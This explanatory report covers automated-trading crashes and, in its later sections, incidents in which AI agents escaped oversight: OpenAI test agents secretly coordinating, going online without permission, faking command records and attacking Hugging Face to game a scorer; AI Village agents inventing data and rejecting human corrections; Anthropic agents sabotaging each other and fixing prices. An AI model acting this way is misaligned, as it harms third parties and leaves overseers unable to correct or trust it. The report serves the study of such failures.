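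That doesn't clear the fast traders entirely. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that they were very good at trading just before a price changed. On the three ordinary days, they accounted for 34% of the volume from buyers who accepted the best available offer. Their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before that offer rose and 15% in the first 100 after. This pattern fits what economists call sniping, in which a fast trader takes up an offer before a slower one can withdraw it. Traders who keep losing this way have a reason to offer less, especially when prices are volatile. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of others. They left that sentence out of the published abstract.

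The finding that the fast traders did not change their behaviour can be read as a defence or a criticism of them. A program that traded on 6 May exactly as it did on 3 May did not overreact to the falling prices, but it also did not respond to the near absence of buyers. The statistical result is weaker than it sounds, because prices fell for only 808 seconds, which is a short time in which to detect a change, and failing to find a difference does not show that there was none.

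The paper is also not fully independent of the official account. The regulators' staff based part of their E-Mini narrative on an early version of the paper, and all four authors had at some point worked for the CFTC or under contract to it. Agreement between the two accounts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

### Other explanations

Some critics doubted that the fund's sale was the trigger. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately and had only posted offers for others to accept. If so, the fund was waiting for buyers rather than accepting lower and lower prices to sell at once. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, studied the fund's orders and found that half were orders to sell immediately at the market price.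 This contradicts Nanex's claim that the fund never sent such orders, though the other half still fit Nanex's description.

Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the link between markets. They argue that the usual arbitrage between the E-Mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. This would have cut E-Mini sellers off from buyers in the much larger share market when they needed them. The economists Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that trading was abnormally one-sided hours before the crash, so the fund may have been selling into a market that was already in trouble.

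These accounts conflict less than they seem to. By the regulators' figures, the fund accounted for about 35,000 of the more than 80,000 contracts that longer-term investors sold net between 2:32 and 2:45, while longer-term buyers took about 50,000. Without the fund's sale, and with nothing else changed, buyers and sellers would have been roughly in balance. Some buyers came in only because the price had dropped, so other things would have changed too, but the calculation still suggests that the sale was important. The seller had done much the same thing before without a crash, so the sale was hardly enough on its own. The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton, in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010), concluded that there was "no one culprit".

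In April 2015, five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice and the CFTC brought charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. A large block of fake sell orders makes other traders and their programs expect the price to fall. The authorities alleged that Sarao's software had kept such orders in the market on 6 May and had contributed to the crash by adding to the imbalance beforehand. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

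His plea established that he had spoofed, but not that he had caused the crash. There is good reason to doubt that he was its main cause, since he had used similar methods on many other days when no crash followed. He may have added to the pressure on a market that was already short of buyers. The best evidence on the crash, the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, could not have identified his spoofing because it had no data on orders that never led to a trade, which are what spoofing consists of.

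The fund squeezed more than five hours of selling into twenty minutes on 6 May, and the speed of that sale probably mattered most. The machines' millisecond reaction times played a smaller and less certain part. They helped to inflate the trading volume that the fund's program was following, and they may have discouraged slower traders from making offers. Kirilenko and colleagues cite economic models in which a large enough sale causes a crash simply because intermediaries can bear only so much risk. Such a crash could happen without fast machines, but people would have more time to respond if the machines were slower.

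### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's failure on 1 August 2012 to a copying error. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

One of Knight's programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

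In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading scheme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. The technician who copied the code missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second review.

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, the eighth server received orders with the switch on and started Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS did not get that information. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight was left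 with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning.

Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions over 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The average is a little misleading because Knight did not lose money at an even rate, and the final figure depended on the prices at which it could get rid of the shares. The positions grew by about $148 million a minute, which by coincidence is almost exactly the average pace at which the fund had sold E-Minis before the pause on 6 May 2010.

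In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones.

#### Why nobody stopped it

Knight's staff had warning nearly an hour and a half before trading opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault.

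When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. But that account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one came from. The monitoring screen had no automatic alarms and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them by heart. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its figures that morning were inaccurate.

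The account had a $2 million limit. If the positions grew at their average pace, they passed it in about one second. No program connected the limit to the router, so trading continued. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders then activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too.

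In terms of the previous section's inequality, Knight's staff detected the problem quickly and could have acted easily, but they spent most of the time trying to understand it before they stopped it. Disconnecting the router would have required no diagnosis. They also had little excuse for being unprepared. In October 2011, another Knight system had used leftover test data to trade on a Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

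Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. By the time the SEC announced the penalty in October 2013, Knight's parent company had combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

### One firm's error and everyone's reaction

On 15 October 2014, something like the flash crash happened in the market for US government bonds, one of the largest and most active in the world. This time prices shot up. The yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and recovered within twelve minutes. US authorities investigated but could not trace the move to a single cause, such as a fund's badly chosen program or a faulty server. Kirilenko and colleagues observe that the flash crash had seemed an isolated event until then, and suggest that such episodes may be part of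 a "new normal". This is only one more case, but it makes it harder to blame the 6 May crash on one careless seller.

The fund's program and Knight's router both lacked feedback on the effects of their own actions. The fund's program did not factor in the price it was pushing down, and the router did not receive the count of shares it had already traded. Simple safeguards, a price limit on the program and a working counter on the router, would have prevented much of the damage.

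The people in charge also had minutes to act in both cases. The fund's sale ran for nine minutes before the steep fall began, and Knight's staff had 45 minutes. That was enough time to stop the trading, but they had no reason to be sure they should, and waiting for one is expensive when programs trade this quickly.

The cases differ in who could have stopped them. Knight's trouble came from its own code running on its own servers, and would have continued however anyone else reacted. The false orders went out at a steady rate, so stopping them in half the time would have saved about half the loss. An automatic link between the $2 million limit and the router might have prevented nearly all of it.

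On 6 May 2010, only the exchange could stop all the trading programs at once. The fund could have cancelled its own sale, and each high-frequency trader could have switched off its own program, but none of them could see what the others were about to do. In the share market, firms did switch off their programs, each for good reasons, and some shares then began to sell for a cent.

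## Are faster markets more fragile, and does newer AI change that?

The flash crash of 2010 had thousands of smaller counterparts. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 crashes and jumps in share prices from 2006 to 2011 that were over before a person could react. The paper concludes that markets behave differently at timescales below about a second, where only machines can trade. Later researchers agree that these events are common, but several think that thin markets and the rules for routing orders explain them better than speed does.

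### Crashes that last less than 1.5 seconds

Johnson and colleagues counted a fall as a crash if the price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and dropped by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern upward. The data came from Nanex, which disputed the official account of the flash crash, and Nanex's Eric Hunsader co-wrote the paper. *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), the University of Miami's announcement of the journal version, dates the events from January 2006 to February 2011. That period had about 1,300 trading days, so the researchers found about 14 events a day across all the shares they followed.

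*Study links ultrafast machine trading with risk of crash* (Owano, 2012) describes an example from 4 November 2009, when shares in the bond insurer Ambac fell by 14% in 25 milliseconds, in 20 successive steps. The fall was only 22 cents, because the shares cost about $1.57.

Very short events were the most common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000 milliseconds. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Price changes over hours and days roughly follow such a law too. The fit broke down as the researchers added shorter events, at about 950 milliseconds for spikes and 650 milliseconds for crashes.

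A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in trouble. Johnson and colleagues interpreted the break in the pattern as the point where people stop taking part in the market. They suggested that traders respond faster to crashes than to spikes because most own shares and see a fall as a danger. They may be right, but the explanation looks as if it was fitted to the numbers afterwards, and the data did not show who was trading at any speed.

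### The crowding model

Johnson and colleagues blamed the events on crowds of similar algorithms. In their model, *N* traders watch the last *m* price moves, recorded only as up or down. Each trader holds a few strategies for turning such patterns into decisions to buy or sell. It uses whichever has worked best lately, and sits out if none has worked well enough. The model has 2^(*m*+1) different strategies, so the number of strategies per trader is

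$$\eta = \frac{2^{m+1}}{N}$$

When η is above 1, traders rarely share a strategy and their orders mostly cancel out. When it is below 1, many traders follow the same strategy and buy or sell together. Suppose 1,000 traders each remember 13 price moves. They have 16,384 strategies to choose from, and the paper's formulas give a typical price swing of about 31 units, where a unit is the effect of one trader's order. If they remember only four moves, they have 32 strategies and the typical swing is at least 102 units. Doubling the number of traders doubles the swing when they remember four moves and raises it by about 37% when they remember 13.

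Speed matters here because fast programs have to be simple. Johnson and Zhao explain in *Brave new world*, a review for a UK government project on computer trading, that a program racing others has no time for long calculations or many data look-ups. Firms also hire from the same pool of people, who attend the same conferences and read the same magazines. Since trading firms keep their methods secret, nobody would notice if many of them ended up with nearly the same algorithm.

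This is a plausible account of how machines could crash a price without anyone intending it. It also implies a remedy, since adding traders that do the opposite of the most popular strategies made the model's crashes about ten times smaller. But the model produces crowding when memory is short, and the researchers assumed that memory is short when trading is fast. They did not observe any algorithms, and they said data on who made each trade might be needed to choose between their explanation and others.

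### A crowd or a single order?

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, used the same definition but found a different cause. They chose the four months with the most crashes, September to November 2008 and May 2010, and examined 5,140 events. The average event moved the price by 2.45% in 413 milliseconds over 19 trades.

They traced most of these events to a gap in US trading rules. The rules forbid an exchange to trade at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, but they protect only the top offer in each exchange's order book, the list of offers waiting there. Suppose buyers on exchange A want 100 shares at $50.00, 200 at $49.80 and 700 at $49.50, while buyers on exchange B want 100 at $50.00 and 5,000 at $49.99. A trader with 1,100 shares to sell can satisfy the rules by selling 100 on B and the other 1,000 on A. The price on A falls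 by 1%, although buyers on B would have taken the last 900 shares at $49.99.

An intermarket sweep order does this very quickly. The exchange executes it at once without checking prices elsewhere, because the sender has taken responsibility for dealing with the best offers on other exchanges. Golub and colleagues attributed 67.85% of the events to sweep orders. In another 4.64%, the exchange itself had forwarded part of an ordinary order and filled the rest from its own book. They could not classify the remaining 27.51%.

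In one of their examples, Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89, or 1.6%, in less than 400 milliseconds on 7 October 2008, then immediately recovered. The last 57 of the 58 trades were marked as sweep orders.

Johnson and colleagues had rejected regulatory explanations because spikes were about as common as crashes, which a rule that applied only to falling prices could not account for. But the gap that Golub and colleagues describe applies to both rising and falling prices. It may also explain why so many events are shorter than human reaction time. An exchange can fill a large order in milliseconds, so one such order can cause a very short crash without any crowd.

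Speed still plays a part in this account. Golub and colleagues thought that high-frequency traders probably sent the orders, since ordinary investors cannot use sweep orders and the events were so fast, though they called this speculation. In 38% of the events, traders cancelled the best offers on display before the public price feed could show the change, so slower traders saw offers that no longer existed. The average spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, also widened from 0.24% in the minute before an event to 0.58% in the minute after, so trading cost more even after the crash was over.

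### Thin order books

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) repeated the search in later data for 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years. It found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. About a third of the 2021 events came on a single day, 28 January, when a buying frenzy forced up the prices of shares that some investors had bet against. American Airlines alone had 444 events.

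Large price jumps during these events tended to follow small amounts of trading, and the spread was widening before an event began. Most events happened just after the main trading session opened or closed, when traders cancel many orders. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that cancellations leave gaps in the order book, and that an ordinary order then makes the price jump across a gap. On this view, it matters little whether a human or a machine sends the order. They also report that a single large order set off 60% of the events their group had studied in 2007 and 2008, which fits Golub and colleagues' account better than the explanation that a crowd caused them.

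Prices often did not recover as quickly as in the Goldman Sachs example. In most cases the price stayed near its extreme right after the jump, and it became clear within the next 50 to 100 trades whether it would recover almost fully or only partly. Some of these jumps may therefore have moved the price towards a level that traders accepted.

Henrichs and colleagues say their results do not depend on which kinds of traders are in the market. This claim goes further than their evidence, because they had no data on who traded, and computers already did much of the trading in all the years they compared.

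The number of events over time does not show whether faster trading makes them more common. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017), the group's earlier study, found 5,529 events among S&P 500 companies in 2007 and 2008, an average of at least 5.5 per company per year. Using the same two-second limit, the later samples had 5.9 per company in 2014 and 15.6 in 2021. The rate in 2014 was about the same as in 2007 and 2008, although trading had become faster. But the earlier period included a financial crisis and 2014 did not, so we might have expected the rate to fall. Financial companies averaged 33 events each in the earlier study, more than twice as many as companies in any other sector, and Morgan Stanley had 717. Trouble in an industry seems to affect the number of events at least as much as trading speed does.

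### Do fast traders help or leave?

If gaps in the order book cause these crashes, fast traders matter because they now supply many of the waiting offers and usually have no duty to keep doing so when prices fall.

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) compared high-frequency traders with everyone else in US data from 2008 and 2009. It defined extreme movements as the largest 0.1% of ten-second price changes, which works out to an average of two or three per share each trading day. When a single share moved sharply, the fast traders on average traded against the movement and so dampened it. When several shares moved sharply at once, they mostly traded in the same direction as the movements. The study found little evidence that fast traders caused the movements.

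This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the fast traders stopped helping when many shares fell at once. A sharp fall in one share is mainly a problem for the people trading it, but a fall in many at once can threaten the whole market.

*HFTs and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019) studied 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and found a different result, even for single shares. During extreme movements lasting 1.5 seconds, fast traders made the movement worse and slower traders helped the price recover. The results for crashes as Nanex defines them were ambiguous. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because a fast trader that sells for one second and buys for the next nine would count as harmful over 1.5 seconds but helpful over ten.

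In normal conditions, the evidence favours automated trading. *HFTs and Flash Events* lists studies that found fast traders narrow spreads, lower trading costs, reduce short-term volatility and make prices reflect information sooner. A well-known study summarised by Golub and colleagues used the New York Stock Exchange's move to automatic quote publication in 2003. It found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies. Another study they summarise found that high-frequency traders offered the best prices for much of the day, but in only about a quarter of the quantity that other traders offered.

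Golub and colleagues object that such studies average over long periods and so hardly register rare events. The 5,140 crashes and spikes that Golub's team found, for example, lasted about 35 minutes in total, spread over four months and many shares. Almost every trade in a market can therefore be cheaper even if the market occasionally breaks down.

Most of these studies compare fast traders with slow ones, which does not show what would happen if the fast ones lost their advantage. Heavy rain provides something close to an experiment, because it interrupts the microwave signals that the fastest firms use to send data between Chicago and New York, temporarily leaving them no faster than firms using cables. Sokolov (2017), in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*, found that liquidity improved and volatility fell during these interruptions. He found a similar improvement after one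 provider changed its business model in a way that reduced speed differences among traders. Rain does not depend on share prices, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than most. It suggests that unequal speed harms markets even where automation itself helps them. Computers kept trading during the interruptions, so the result does not show that markets would work better if people took over trading again.

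### Crashes without fast machines

Markets crashed before high-speed trading systems existed. On 28 May 1962, when people traded on the exchange floor, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 5.7%. On 19 October 1987 it fell by 22.6%, more than twice the drop at the worst moment of the 2010 flash crash. Many large investors in 1987 were using portfolio insurance, a rule under which they sold more index futures as prices fell. Computers calculated the amounts, but the selling took hours. This was the same kind of feedback loop as in 2010, and people failed to stop it even though they had plenty of time to watch it.

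Crowding can also happen without fast trading. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, point to August 2007, when one or more large funds that picked shares by mathematical rules had to sell quickly. Their sales pushed down the value of many other funds' holdings, because the funds had separately built much the same portfolio, despite having no formal connection.

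*An Inherent Instability of Efficient Markets* (Patzelt and Pawelzik, 2013) gives a more general reason to expect crashes. In its model, profitable strategies gain influence and so remove the patterns they exploit. As these patterns disappear, the market becomes extremely sensitive to small disturbances. The model produces price jumps and volatile periods like those in real markets. They arise because traders adapt to one another, and no trader in the model has a speed advantage.

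Speed may still make small crashes more frequent, and it leaves people no time to interrupt them. Johnson and Zhao thought that a person could have stopped even the 2010 crash by halting trading widely enough, but could not stop crashes that last less than a second.

### Newer AI in the markets

The programs in these studies mostly followed rules that people had written, whereas newer systems learn their rules from data and may keep changing them. Aldridge and Krawciw describe one kind that investment firms already use, in which a language model turns each news story into a list of numbers and a second model uses those numbers to predict share prices. In their hypothetical example, a fund retrains the second model every month and licenses the language model from another company. If that company updates the language model, the fund's trading can change even though nothing in the system is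 faulty and no alarm goes off.

There is little good data on how well firms control such systems. Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88% of the finance professionals they surveyed had no working procedures for governing AI agents, but this was an informal LinkedIn poll of self-selected respondents. They also checked official filings, in which 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy for governing it. The filings are better evidence than the poll, although a firm may have a policy it does not mention there.

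Regulators have begun to look at the problem. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together national market regulators, published a report on AI in 2021 and another in 2025 that also covers AI agents. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, both reports found gaps in governance but did not set out detailed controls that firms could use. Aldridge and Krawciw propose such controls themselves, so they have an interest in making this criticism. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* uses the 2010 crash and the 2014 disturbance in US government bonds to argue that advanced AI could increase risks to the whole financial system. The worry is reasonable, but it rests on analogy, since neither event involved AI of this kind.

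The main fear is again that similar models will react alike to the same news. When Aldridge and Krawciw simulated crowding between two trading agents, the risk that both would suffer heavy losses at once rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. The simulation shows that a firm could calculate such a risk, but because all the data were artificial, it does not show how large the risk is in any real market.

### When trading agents learn from each other

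Experiments with learning agents have revealed a problem that the older studies did not cover. Aldridge and Krawciw summarise three recent papers by Dou, two of them co-written with colleagues, that use reinforcement learning, a family of methods that includes Q-learning.

In the 2025 paper, several agents traded on private information about what an asset was worth. Full competition would have moved the price close to that value and left them little profit. Instead, without being told to cooperate or being able to communicate, they learned to trade less aggressively, which kept their profits above the competitive level. This made the price less informative and worsened liquidity.

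The agents reached this outcome in two ways. Sometimes they used the price as a trigger. In the usual form of this strategy, each trader holds back as long as the price suggests that the others are holding back too, and otherwise trades aggressively for a while. At other times the cause was a flaw in how the agents learned. An agent that trades aggressively and loses money through bad luck may give up on aggressive trading too early, even if it would be profitable on average. When all the agents make this mistake, they all trade cautiously.

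In the 2026 papers, agents traded during price bubbles. Depending on conditions, they either failed to coordinate, which kept prices steadier, or learned to ride the bubble together, which made prices less stable. When other traders were chasing rising prices, agents that could plan ahead learned to create bubbles and profit from them.

These simulated markets have a few agents and simple rules, and collusion that develops over long training in a fixed environment might not survive in a real market that keeps changing. But the simulations do show that a regulator who looks only for agreements or bad intentions could miss the problem completely.

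### What carries over to AI agents

Johnson and colleagues argued that fast algorithms crowd into the same strategies because speed forces them to be simple. This part of their theory fits language-model agents badly, because language models are neither simple nor fast by trading standards. They are unlikely to compete over milliseconds themselves, though they may decide what faster programs buy and sell.

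The arithmetic of crowding still applies, because agents can behave alike for other reasons, such as running on the same underlying model. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell one unit. If they decide independently, the typical imbalance between buying and selling is about 32 units. If they run on ten models, and agents on the same model all act the same way, it is about 316. If they all run on one model, it is 1,000. Real agents would fall in between. A crowd of slower agents would take longer to move a price, perhaps hours or days as in 2007. That gives people more time to respond but makes the pattern harder to recognise.

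Golub and colleagues' finding should also apply to AI agents, because a large order that empties one exchange's order book will crash the price there no matter who or what sent it. Their remedies, such as banning sweep orders, would not require anyone to understand how an AI agent makes decisions.

The evidence that fast traders usually steady the prices of single shares applies much less well to newer AI. It comes from particular firms' programs in 2008 and 2009, and it depends on how those programs responded to sharp price moves. An agent that retrains every month may have learned to respond differently by the next crash, and its owner may never have seen it trade in one.

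## What have AI agents done when they interact with little human monitoring?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had not asked them to. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were behind it. OpenAI missed the attack even though it lasted much longer than a trading crash, which can be over in minutes.

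Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment from OpenAI but used free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They also admit considering whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. The other account, a technical report by OpenAI, drew partly on their work, so the two are not fully independent.

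### Seven hundred agents and a misunderstanding

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. It gave tens of thousands of agents a task each and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

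Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board.

Within hours the agents had worked out the answers the test was looking for. But they had inferred from a research paper that the scoring program would read their records and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check. Hundreds of agents then worked for days on joint projects to get past the check they imagined, rather than just submitting the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway because they expected it to help the group.

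The agents on the board were somewhat organised. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruit's own task but give the group information. Early on 11 July, one agent showed that it could extract data from Hugging Face's servers. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack then, and the share soon rose above 90%.

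| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and more agents started leaving notes | OpenAI reports no response |
| 26 May | Agents got onto the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and going online |
| 26–27 June | Agents took control of an internal server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff found the board, but those on call advised that the test need not stop |
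| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents knocked the server out | Staff discovered the intrusion and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages |
| 7–8 July | Agents set up a new board | Staff had approved a restart of the tests |
| 10 July | An agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed online and posted them | OpenAI reports no response |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July |
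| 16–17 July | Agents remained active inside OpenAI | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert and staff investigated |
| 20 July | OpenAI began shutting the tests down | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on alerts that OpenAI missed or did not act on. According to its entry for 4–6 July, staff rebuilt the server and closed the route the agents had used to take control of it, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. Two days later, the agents were communicating again.

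OpenAI finally learned the truth almost by accident. Its staff found some stolen login details and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because an attacker had used them.

The first theft of data from Hugging Face came about 54 hours after the first message on the new main board. Eleven and a half hours later, the agents could run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers. In terms of the earlier inequality, the harm time was long, but detecting and understanding the problem took all of it. OpenAI says the automated monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A company's test of its own system in hindsight is not strong evidence, but a warning that early would have left time to act.

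The conditions were unusual. The model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and to collaborate, and the agents ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. In a later test, adding the instructions and software of the public products made such break-ins over a hundred times less likely, though a company running a hundred times as many agents could still see about as many break-ins. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

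### Who could have read 70,000 messages?

The agents wrote 70,000 messages in about 121 hours, an average of one every six seconds. At 10 seconds a message, one person would need about 194 hours to read them all, or 24 eight-hour working days, and would have fallen further behind every hour even when reading day and night.

For a company of OpenAI's size, however, 194 hours of reading is not much. Five people working eight-hour shifts could have read everything within the five days. In the first six hours, 76 agents posted 1,953 messages, which one person could have read in about five and a half hours. By the end of those six hours, the board was already full of talk about cheating.

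The figure of 10 seconds per item is probably too low. The message that started the main board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". An agent was asking for ideas because it could find no use for the flaw it had to exploit. Other agents seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. A person would have to look up the task, the flaw and the earlier messages. If that took two minutes each time, the reading would take about 2,300 hours and require 58 people instead of five. About 6,000 of the items were files, which take longer to read.

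The messages also contain only what the agents told each other. Their reasoning and actions are in about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or 32 years of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. By the end, OpenAI let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, and they estimate they used about $400,000 of computing credits. The AI readers were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken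 part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

The transcripts were not completely trustworthy, because in about 7% of them agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. Figures such as the 90% participation rate come from AI-assisted reading of the transcripts, so they are good estimates at best.

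### The contact list that never existed

People can also watch a group of agents closely, understand exactly what has gone wrong and still fail to correct it. This happened in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on different companies' models share a group chat and work towards a common goal. In 2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco. AI Digest, which runs the experiment, says in its *Season 2 Recap* that the model o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people and told another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name.

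All four agents then searched for the missing list for four days, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. One agent tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. According to AI Digest's daily log, o3 also reported digital fingerprints (codes calculated from a file's contents) for files that did not exist.

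The agents ran for only two hours a day, so the whole search took at most eight hours of running time, a pace people could follow. But each agent had written the list into its memory file, which it read at the start of every session. This made the list hard to correct, because people sent their corrections as chat messages, and these contradicted four sets of notes that all agreed. The notes agreed because they had the same source, but each agent may have taken the agreement as confirmation.

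Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes an episode, possibly the same one, in which agents treated such a correction as gaslighting. One of them later wrote a history that presents the episode as the moment when the group learned to trust its shared experience over official statements. In another case, an administrator explained that a technical fault had affected an agent. The other agents still kept their vote to exclude that agent, and one of them recorded in its memory that the agent had falsely claimed to have had problems.

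False claims in the Village can also grow as agents treat each other's summaries as evidence. The agents offered charities a tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits, and Heifer International replied with a polite rejection, probably an automated one. The agents recorded the reply as proof that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

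Kozobarich studied the Village as a field observer and notes that it is not a controlled experiment. The models in the contact-list episode are also old now. But the Village has grown from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day, so there are 27 times as many agent-hours to monitor.

### Experiments with copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports more controlled tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave groups of Claude agents shared tasks to see what would go wrong.

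Copies of one model often did the same thing. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 created separate versions of the code with the same name. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and come from different companies, but still less than among people.

Similar behaviour caused problems when agents had to share a scarce resource. In one experiment, agents submitted jobs to a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote small background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

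Language-model agents take steps slowly, but the programs they write can run at the speed of normal software. The agent in the first section's example takes 360 steps an hour, while a program that makes 30 requests a second makes 108,000 in the same time. The agent only has to write the program once, so someone watching its steps sees one ordinary-looking decision before the requests begin.

In another experiment, three agents each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They locked each other's accounts and wrote programs, some with misleading names, that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent winning by force or did not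 end within the four-hour limit. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some runs one agent had first locked out the others.

The truces are encouraging because in many of them the agents removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to step in. But Anthropic found that more capable models were not always more cooperative and could take forceful action more quickly. Most conflicts between newer models ended within two hours, so a supervisor who checked twice a day would usually have seen only the outcome.

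Anthropic's agents also fixed prices, without the long training that the simulated traders in the previous section needed. Three to eight agents sold the same goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they didn't, they used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny.

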